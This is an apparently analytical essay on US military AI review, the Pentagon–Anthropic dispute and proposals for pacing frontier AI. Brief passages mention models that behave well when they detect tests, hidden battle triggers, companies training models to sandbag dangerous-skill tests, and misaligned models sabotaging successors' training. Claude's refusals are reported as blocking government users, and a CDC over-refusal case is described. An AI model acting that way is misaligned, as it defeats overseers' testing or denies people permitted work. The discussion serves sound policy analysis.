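Testing is harder for frontier models than for older military AI. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the older systems did one task and stayed fixed, so a force could test them once. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly. A model that summarises reports well may still estimate fuel needs badly, and an update can change its performance on either task.

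The order of the steps can matter more than their length. Suppose the contract takes 60 days, security 90, data access 60, testing 45, legal review 30 and training 30. The steps take 315 days if done one after another. If the first three start together, and testing and legal review then run side by side before training, the total is 165 days, which saves 150 days without dropping a check. Abolishing the test would save 45 days in the sequential schedule but only 15 in the overlapping one, because the legal review would still take 30.

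These durations are invented, and a real office cannot always do its tasks at the same time. Testers may need the force's own data before they can start, for example. But a government that wants to know how long testing delays a system should compare when the system would be in use with and without the test. The difference is often less than the length of the test.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

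The strictest American review applies to autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so an operator need not approve each shot. The weapon must work as intended in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. It must also stay within the time and area its commander has set, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. If a software change alters how the weapon behaves, testers must examine it again.

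Senior officials must approve such a weapon twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the undersecretary in charge of research for the first and the one in charge of acquisition for the second. Officials can use the first review to stop a bad idea before the Pentagon has spent much on it, and the second to catch design changes made during development. The deputy secretary of defence may waive these two reviews if there is an urgent military need, but may not waive the legal review.

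Large categories of weapons are exempt from senior approval. One is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. This probably includes an AI module that keeps a Ukrainian-style drone flying towards its pilot's target after jamming. Another is supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. A Patriot battery guarding a base could qualify, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review.

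The directive also does not cover software that only advises people. Maven recommends targets but is not itself a weapon, so it needs no approval from the three officials, even though a wrong recommendation can kill as many people as a faulty missile. Making the directive weaker or stronger would therefore not change how soon decision-support or office software comes into use, or how safe it is.

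### What Congress and the White House added

Congress added checks of its own in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The act orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and oversee their use. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard assessment method that covers areas such as performance, security and testing, and the Pentagon must apply it to its major AI systems by the start of 2028. Other sections call for a department-wide policy on AI security, shared test environments and a committee to study more advanced AI. The Pentagon must also notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09.

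These requirements are law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them, but they are slow. If the Pentagon adopted one new model every two months from January 2026, it would have about eight in use before the standard method was due. The shared test environments may do more for both speed and safety, since each project would otherwise have to build its own.

Trump then issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and the accompanying guidance, which had listed uses of AI that national security agencies were to avoid altogether. The four aims of NSPM-11 are for agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay", adapt commercial technology from many suppliers, make sure it works, and hold commanders accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties.

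Under "assurance", the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor and correct the system's operation. Agencies must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing its tools during an operation, but it could also delay repairs, since a supplier that finds a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it. Contracts could avoid this delay by approving urgent safety fixes in advance.

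Kane and Chaudhry criticise NSPM-11 for naming no office responsible for assurance and providing no money for it. They are largely right, though the memorandum assigns some of the work to named officials. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. A planned AI test range depends on Congress funding it. Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that 30-day limit comes from Hegseth's January strategy and is not in the memorandum's public text.

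Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of the defence committees may know more than the public does. Tan, writing six weeks before the deadline, wanted the directive's definitions updated rather than rewritten. The outcome matters more than it would have a year earlier because suppliers now have to accept "any lawful use" of their models. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so the directive is one of the few remaining rules that limit them.

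### What happened when the Pentagon cut its reviewers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. The armed services run most weapons tests themselves, but this office approves the test plans for the most important weapons and reports the results independently, so that a service that wants to buy a weapon is not the only judge of whether it works. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year, about 0.03% of the roughly $1 trillion defence budget.

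The office sent six rounds of dismissal notices before a spending law paused them in November 2025, and its staffing has since partly recovered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the cuts included many of the officers who assess individual weapons. If the shortage continues, GAO expects the office to struggle to assess whether weapons work as they should.

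Whether the cuts saved any time is less certain than whether they saved money. Removing a reviewer shortens the wait only if the review disappears too. Suppose an office can finish c reviews a month and receives r requests. If requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision:

average time in months = 1 / (c − r)

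If an office can complete ten reviews a month and receives eight requests, each request takes half a month on average. If the office loses 15% of its capacity and can complete only 8.5, the average rises to two months. If capacity falls below eight, the backlog grows without limit. A force that keeps reviews compulsory but dismisses reviewers will therefore get less checking and more delay.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had a similar shortage of staff. In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported on how the Pentagon applies its own principles for safe and trustworthy AI. The division was meant to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring, and to streamline rules that held up adoption. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026, and that 29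 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February, and officials thought the true number was higher. That is 126 for each of the division's three staff, compared with 38 if all ten posts were filled. The division did not have to review every use, because the services do much of that work, but three people cannot give much help to so many projects or remove many unnecessary rules.

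A council that was supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that working together would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from other services while it built its own AI governance system. Weaker oversight probably slowed adoption in this case, because staff had to work out for themselves what colleagues elsewhere might already have known.

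GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding it, and three did not know. Four had not identified their system's operational risks. Nine had set up oversight bodies or started to. The Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where some of the riskiest uses are. The Air Force complained that companies reveal too little about their models' data and algorithms.

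These answers are a poor guide to the whole department. GAO did not pick the ten systems at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The answers also can't show the effect of Hegseth's January strategy, because GAO's survey ended in August 2025. The council had stopped meeting while Biden was still president, so the neglect began before the policy of accepting more risk, though that policy gives officials less reason to end it. The Pentagon agreed by email to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

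The Pentagon's missed deadline in July 2026 is further evidence that fewer rules do not guarantee speed. Hegseth wanted the pace-setting projects to hold their first demonstrations that month and show that small teams could improve AI quickly in near-operational conditions. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has said nothing about the projects' status. They support much of the rule-cutting and call it long overdue, but they think the Pentagon now lacks the staff, policies and test facilities to use what it buys. The missed deadline could have many causes, and some of the projects, such as GenAI.mil, were plainly running by then, but waiving requirements was not enough to keep the whole program on schedule.

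### Suppliers' limits and the Anthropic dispute

An AI company can provide another check by refusing to let customers use its model for tasks the model cannot do safely. The company often knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone. But it is unelected, may not understand military operations, and has commercial interests.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

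Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for either use. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

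Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February. The United States attacked Iran the next day, still using Claude.

The Pentagon's case is mostly about its dependence on suppliers. A commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know that it will work when ordered to carry out the plan. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier is free to decline the government's business but should not become essential to military missions while keeping control over which lawful missions it will support. Voters can replace the president but not the board of an AI company. If several suppliers each set different limits, a force would also have to keep track of which model it may use for which task.

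Anthropic's case is partly about safety and partly about punishment. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but the administration also tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In October, Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling against it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

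Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before he declared Anthropic a danger to national security. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

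On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also held that it was up to the president and Hegseth to decide "how best to balance the competing risks", so the court did not decide whether Hegseth had balanced them wisely.

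The courts' accounts of Claude's limits seem to conflict, but they partly concern different things. Judge Lin found that the ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model. Separately, Claude's training can lead it to refuse requests. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such a refusal in wartime could do real harm, but the two disputed clauses would not have caused it, and agreeing to "any lawful use" would not have prevented it.

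At the appeals court's hearing in May, two judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to test every supplier's models, but it does not distinguish Claude from its replacements.

The exclusion remained in force in November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

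The dispute increased both risks that Hegseth ranked. The Pentagon lost regular access to a leading model that its staff knew and had to spend months moving classified work to other models. With eight suppliers, another such loss would do less harm. If three of them offered equally good models and each had an independent 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would be 0.1%. But more suppliers mean more testing. If each of the eight released a new model every two months, the Pentagon would have 48 to evaluate in a year, almost one a week. Kane and Chaudhry report that it has not expanded its capacity to evaluate them.

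The Pentagon also lost a restriction on use. The restriction depended on officers obeying it, and it was crude because it ruled out every lethal autonomous use, however well a particular weapon had performed in tests. It was useful as a warning from the people who knew the model best. The Pentagon could keep such warnings without giving suppliers a veto by requiring each supplier to disclose the tasks on which its model fails, and requiring a named official to respond in writing before approving any of those tasks. Without the restriction, the Pentagon's own testers have to find those failures, and the Pentagon dismissed many of those testers in 2025.

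### Checks that add little delay

Some checks barely postpone the first use of a system, because people carry them out automatically or after fielding has begun.

| Check | Delay it adds | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of each new version | Hours or days, once the tests exist | Known tasks with known answers | Situations nobody thought to include |
| Running the new model beside the old one without acting on its output | A few weeks for the new model, none for current work | Target recommendations, logistics | Rare events |
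| Staged fielding | Days or weeks for most users | Office and planning tools | Weapons whose first error may kill |
| Rollback to an earlier version | None | Faults that people notice quickly | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Live trials against a skilled opponent | Weeks or months | Autonomous weapons, cyber agents | Low-risk tools that change often |

Before a force can test models automatically, it has to collect thousands of examples with reliable answers and keep them secret, so that developers cannot train their models on them. It can then run the same test on each new version overnight. Having more examples makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. If an update raised a model's error rate from 2% to 3%, testers would probably notice with 5,000 images, because the difference would be about three times the typical random variation, but they would probably miss it with 200, because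 it would be smaller than the random variation.

Staged fielding gives a system to a few users first. If a planning tool makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 uses, a trial group of 50 people who each use it 20 times a day will meet about one such mistake a day. If they recognise 30% of these mistakes, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one within ten days, after the tool has made about ten. If 500,000 people received the tool on the first day, someone would notice a mistake sooner, but the tool would make about 10,000 of them that day. The ten-day trial would fit within Hegseth's 30-day limit.

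Rollback limits how long a fault lasts once people have found it. It works only if the old version is still available, staff can still use it, and someone has the authority to switch back at night or in the middle of an operation. Contracts need to require the company to keep the old version available, since it may otherwise withdraw that version when it releases a new one.

None of these methods is enough for the most dangerous uses. A trial group would probably not set off a trigger that an enemy had hidden in a model to use in battle. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test might also behave well in front of 50 attentive users. A government also cannot recall a missile it has fired or undo an attack that a rival has already answered. Autonomous weapons and cyber agents therefore still need slow tests before deployment, though a force can save time by testing each new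 version as developers build it, not only at the end.

### The case for removing some checks

A check has drawbacks even when it works. It takes up skilled staff who could be examining something riskier, and it can keep a safer system out of use. If new software would catch outdated targets, strikes continue without it for as long as approval takes. Long checklists can also make people careless, because someone who has to confirm 80 items may stop thinking about any of them.

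Duplicate reviews are the easiest to remove. If three services each spend 60 days on the same security review of the same product, two of the reviews add little. The other two services could accept the first one's results and examine only what differs on their own networks. This is not always safe, since a second team sometimes finds what the first one missed, though it would find more if it tried a different method.

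A check that has never found anything is harder to judge. If reviewers have applied it 200 times without finding a serious fault, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of such faults is below about 1.5% (three divided by 200). If a fault would cost $1 million, the check is worth at most about $15,000 each time, and delaying a useful tool by a few days may cost more. If a fault could cause a $1 billion disaster, the check could be worth up to $15 million each time, even with the same record. A clean record therefore justifies dropping a check on office software much sooner than one on weapons.

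A force can also test whether it needs a check by keeping it for a randomly chosen fifth of low-risk systems and dropping it for the rest. After 1,000 systems, it could use the 200 results to estimate what the check would have caught in the other 800. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could require such a trial whenever it waives a rule. The trial would slow down only a fifth of the systems and would give the board evidence for deciding whether to make the waiver permanent or end it.

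## How the pace of AI could be limited without one side falling behind

If a state takes the time to test its AI and its rival does not, it may fall behind, and the rival's badly tested systems could still start a war. Limits on pace are meant to avoid this by slowing both sides, or by slowing one side only as much as its lead allows. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

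### Limits on models and limits on military use

A government can limit how fast companies develop more capable models, or what its armed forces do with the models they have. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin considers it feasible to regulate how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for example, but sees structural problems in regulating frontier development. Military use is in some ways harder to limit than development, because an army can change how it uses a model without anyone outside noticing, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge data centre that a satellite can see.

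The two kinds of limit also affect a state's position differently. Suppose an army needs ten months to bring a new model into regular use. If companies at home stop improving their models for six months, the army can keep fielding models they have already released, and by the end of the pause it will be four months behind the newest one instead of ten. Its position against a rival would suffer only later, and only if the rival's developers kept going. Slower development would also give testers fewer models to evaluate. If the Pentagon's eight suppliers each released a model every six months instead of every two, the Pentagon would have 16 to test a year instead of 48.

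A limit on a military use of AI takes effect at once. If an army requires a pilot to approve each drone's target and its enemy does not, the army will lose more drones to jamming from the first day of a war. But the limit does not affect other uses, such as logistics, planning and cyber defence.

Proposals for limiting the pace of AI differ in how much they require of rivals. The detection times in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has yet tried most of these arrangements.

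| Arrangement | What it limits | Who checks | What a cheat gains | How soon others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided restraint | A company's or state's own AI | Its own auditors, courts or legislature | A company gains on competitors; foreign rivals have promised nothing | Weeks, if auditors work inside the company |
| A lead spent on safety | The leader's pace, while it stays ahead | Domestic auditors, plus intelligence on the rival | As above | Weeks at home, months for a rival's progress |
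| Conditional restraint | Both sides' pace, as long as each sees the other comply | Each side's intelligence services | Whatever progress it makes before the other reacts | Months, or never for software |
| Shared rules with verification | Computing power, training or certain weapons | Inspectors | The same, but for a shorter time | Days or weeks at declared sites, longer at hidden ones |
| Threatened sabotage | Any project a rival fears enough to attack | Spies | Possibly a decisive lead | Unknown |

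### Promises that bind only those who make them

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

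The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and does not limit the pace of AI. Audits alone do not slow a race in Gan's model, and the accord does not require companies to publish what the auditors find. A company that neglected its controls would save staff and computing power, and the public might never find out, even if its auditor and board knew within weeks. Amazon did not sign the accord, and two months later it released the best American open-weight model.

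Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord's text leaves room for later laws.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, which would need government support because some such agreements are legally difficult, and that democracies then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part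 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more about misalignment from today's models than they could from those of 2023. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such limits, since a rule that slowed every company equally would help the leaders stay in front.

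### Spending a lead on safety

A state that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out several ways the American government could do this on its own.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A longer-lasting rule might require them to use at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. Inspectors would then not have to judge whether an experiment was really about safety, because a company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. Another option is to let companies use only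 models at least nine months old for their own AI research. This would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor.

The group's preferred rule would limit risk directly, but would take longer to prepare. Each company would make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its work is safe enough to continue. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the company's risk over the coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The government might then forbid any company from running more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in a month.

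That 1% comes from the scenario Gan also used, in which the last stage of development takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. The group thinks a good set of safety rules could cut this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which it converts into roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the total risk would reach 40% after 17 months and about 60% if the stage took 30 months. The monthly cap therefore has to fall as development slows, or the extra months will increase the total risk instead of reducing it.

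The AI Futures Project accepts that a 1% monthly risk is enormous. It is about 14,000 times the rate of catastrophic failure that US aviation rules allow, which is one in a billion per hour of flight. The group doubts that companies could easily keep the risk down to even 1% a month while AI is changing so quickly.

Companies could cheat by training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Assessors might catch this by retraining the model on those skills or by searching the company's records for such training. Abuse by the government is harder to prevent. Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on judgement, so officials could use them against a company they dislike, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic shows this is a realistic worry. Shares of computing power leave less room for favouritism because auditors can measure them.

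It is uncertain how long American companies could slow down before China caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and use American algorithms. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind in December, so the lead may now be shorter than the group assumed. Slowing down could lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models, since a hostile government might now steal a new model soon after its developers finish it.

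In Gan's model, which is only a rough guide, the best common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% if it can delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, and to 6% if there is no limit on the delay. On these assumptions, using a one-year lead to slow down is well worthwhile, but most of the possible reduction in risk depends on the rival slowing down too.

### Restraint that depends on the rival

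A state can also slow down on condition that its rival does the same. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States tighten its cap on risk if China adopts similar rules, and relax it if China speeds up. This approach doesn't require a treaty, but each side has to be able to see what the other is doing.

Suppose both sides halve their pace, but one secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month of progress for every month until the other returns to full speed. If the other side takes six months to notice and two more to speed up again, the cheat gains four months. A state that started six months ahead would still lead by two months after its rival cheated, but a state that started six months behind would end up ten months behind. The trailing state therefore needs to detect cheating sooner, though it often has poorer intelligence. If both sides had stopped completely instead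 of halving their pace, the cheat would have gained eight months, so a smaller slowdown also reduces the reward for cheating.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its pace. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to the United States in September, in what would be the first such dialogue under Trump. During the visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and described those steps in a fact sheet, which Amodei welcomed.

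The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that commitment. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments recorded it in writing.

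An unwritten commitment is a weak basis for conditional restraint, because the two sides can later disagree about what it covered. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that a commander switches on a system that then chooses thousands of targets. The hotline may be more useful at first, because it could help a government explain within minutes that a strike was an accident, though it would not slow either side down.

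### Shared rules and what inspectors can check

Inspectors can count missiles because they are large and do only one job. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Software is much harder to inspect. Anyone with access can copy a targeting model onto a small drive, and the chips that run it can also run a chatbot. A drone that waits for its pilot's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a technician could turn one into the other with a software update soon after the inspectors leave. Inspection can also weaken the side that allows it, since a foreign officer who learns how a model recognises tanks can use that knowledge to hide them.

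| What inspectors could check | How | How a state could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales records and random checks of serial numbers | Smuggle chips or make its own in secret |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, devices that monitor network traffic | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Testing procedures | Exchanges of test methods, observers at some trials | Field a different version from the one it tested |
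| Human control of nuclear weapons | Published doctrine, talks between officers, observed exercises | Automate part of the process in secret |

The checks work best for frontier training. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The site then needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide. Inspectors can check chips by sampling. If a state has registered a million chips and moved 2% of them to a secret site, inspectors who ask to see 150 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling will not find chips that the state never registered, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute".

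Tracking chips and data centres does not help much with limiting weapons. The $300 guidance modules on Ukrainian drones do not need a data centre, and an inspector who could account for every advanced chip in a country would still not know what its drones do after they lose their signal. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control may be worth having even without inspection, because neither government gains much by risking a mistaken launch by a machine.

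In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments use shared rules to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reports that the plan includes a temporary pause in frontier research, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the benefits of AI without the worst risks. The group admits that a deal with China would take much longer to arrange than domestic rules, partly because the two governments would have to agree on the auditors. If the governments needed a pause before inspectors had the right tools, they might have to switch off most of their advanced chips.

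Other proposals are modelled on nuclear treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI, and an agreement to let states import advanced chips only if the agency has certified their rules. States without chip factories would have a strong reason to join, but the import restriction would put little pressure on a state that can make its own chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, aiming to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

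### The UN talks and the REAIM summits

Diplomats have spent much longer on autonomous weapons than on frontier models. Government experts have met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to finish a text that could lead to negotiations. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the experts to complete their work, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force.

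The documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are less demanding, but they have been losing support. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries backed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China declined. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

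The Spanish declaration covers human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. It is not binding, and nobody checks compliance. A signatory that skipped its tests might save a few months, and others would probably learn of it only after an accident. Careful states give up little by signing, since they would do most of these things anyway, and common standards could make it easier for allies to trust each other's systems. But the declaration cannot reassure a government worried about American or Chinese weapons.

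### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain rivals without their consent. They expect that a state close to dominating others through AI would face sabotage before it succeeded. Rivals might start by spying, then corrupt training runs and launch cyberattacks on data centres' power supplies, and bomb the data centres if all else failed. They argue that fear of sabotage would deter every state from trying, and call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliated advocacy group, wants the United States to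 gather more intelligence on foreign frontier AI and develop the offensive cyber capabilities needed to make the threat of sabotage credible.

Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival's project succeeded and gave the rival dominance. An attack on the project would have a 60% chance of working and would bring retaliation that did 30 units of harm. Attacking is then worthwhile if the state thinks the project is more than 50% likely to succeed (30 divided by 60). If the attack had only a 35% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 86%. Developers can raise it further by spreading training over many sites or hiding copies of the model, which also makes inspection harder.

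Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence is misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on attacking first. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the threat should be tied to earlier and more visible steps than the start of rapid AI self-improvement, which is hard to observe and may come too late to act on.

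Preventive sabotage depends heavily on good intelligence. Mistaken American fears of a missile gap led to wasteful spending, but a similar error under a doctrine of preventive sabotage could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. The threat of sabotage is also useless against most military AI, since no single data centre is worth bombing to stop an army from improving its drones.

### Whether military exemptions defeat civilian rules

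Governments usually keep their armed forces out of civilian AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Such an exemption might defeat a limit on the pace of AI if it lets armed forces train new models, but not if it only lets them use existing ones, because that does not make the frontier advance any faster.

Suppose a country's armed forces control 5% of its AI computing power and companies control the other 95%. Under the rule that leaves companies 5% of their computing power for capability research, they would together have 4.75% of the national total for that work. An exempt military laboratory that used its whole share for capability research could therefore do slightly more of it than the entire industry. If rival countries could not inspect the laboratory, they would have good reason to assume it was doing this and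 to exempt their own laboratories.

The proposed minimum for customers has a similar weakness. A defence ministry counts as an outside customer, so a company could serve it with a large share of its computing power, and the ministry could use the model's answers to train another model. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outsiders, but this would not stop a ministry from training its own model. A better exemption would cover military use of models but keep all large training runs under the common limit. Inspectors would need to know only how much computing power a training run used, not its purpose.

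### The case against pacing

A state that limits its pace of AI development gives up some of its position now in return for safety that may not arrive. Even Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against dangerous AI. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) opposes Amodei's more limited plan as well. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, cited by Roussel and colleagues, note that soon after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the Chinese company Alibaba announced plans for it backed by more than $53 billion.

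The timing of a slowdown is the hardest problem for its supporters, because a state can use up its lead only once. If it uses a six-month lead to slow down in 2026 and the really dangerous AI systems arrive in 2028, it will be level with its rival by then, and models of AI races predict the deepest cuts to safety when rivals are level. The AI Futures Project replies that early limits on the pace of AI set a precedent and give governments practice. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits would be useful today, but all of them support a moderate trial.

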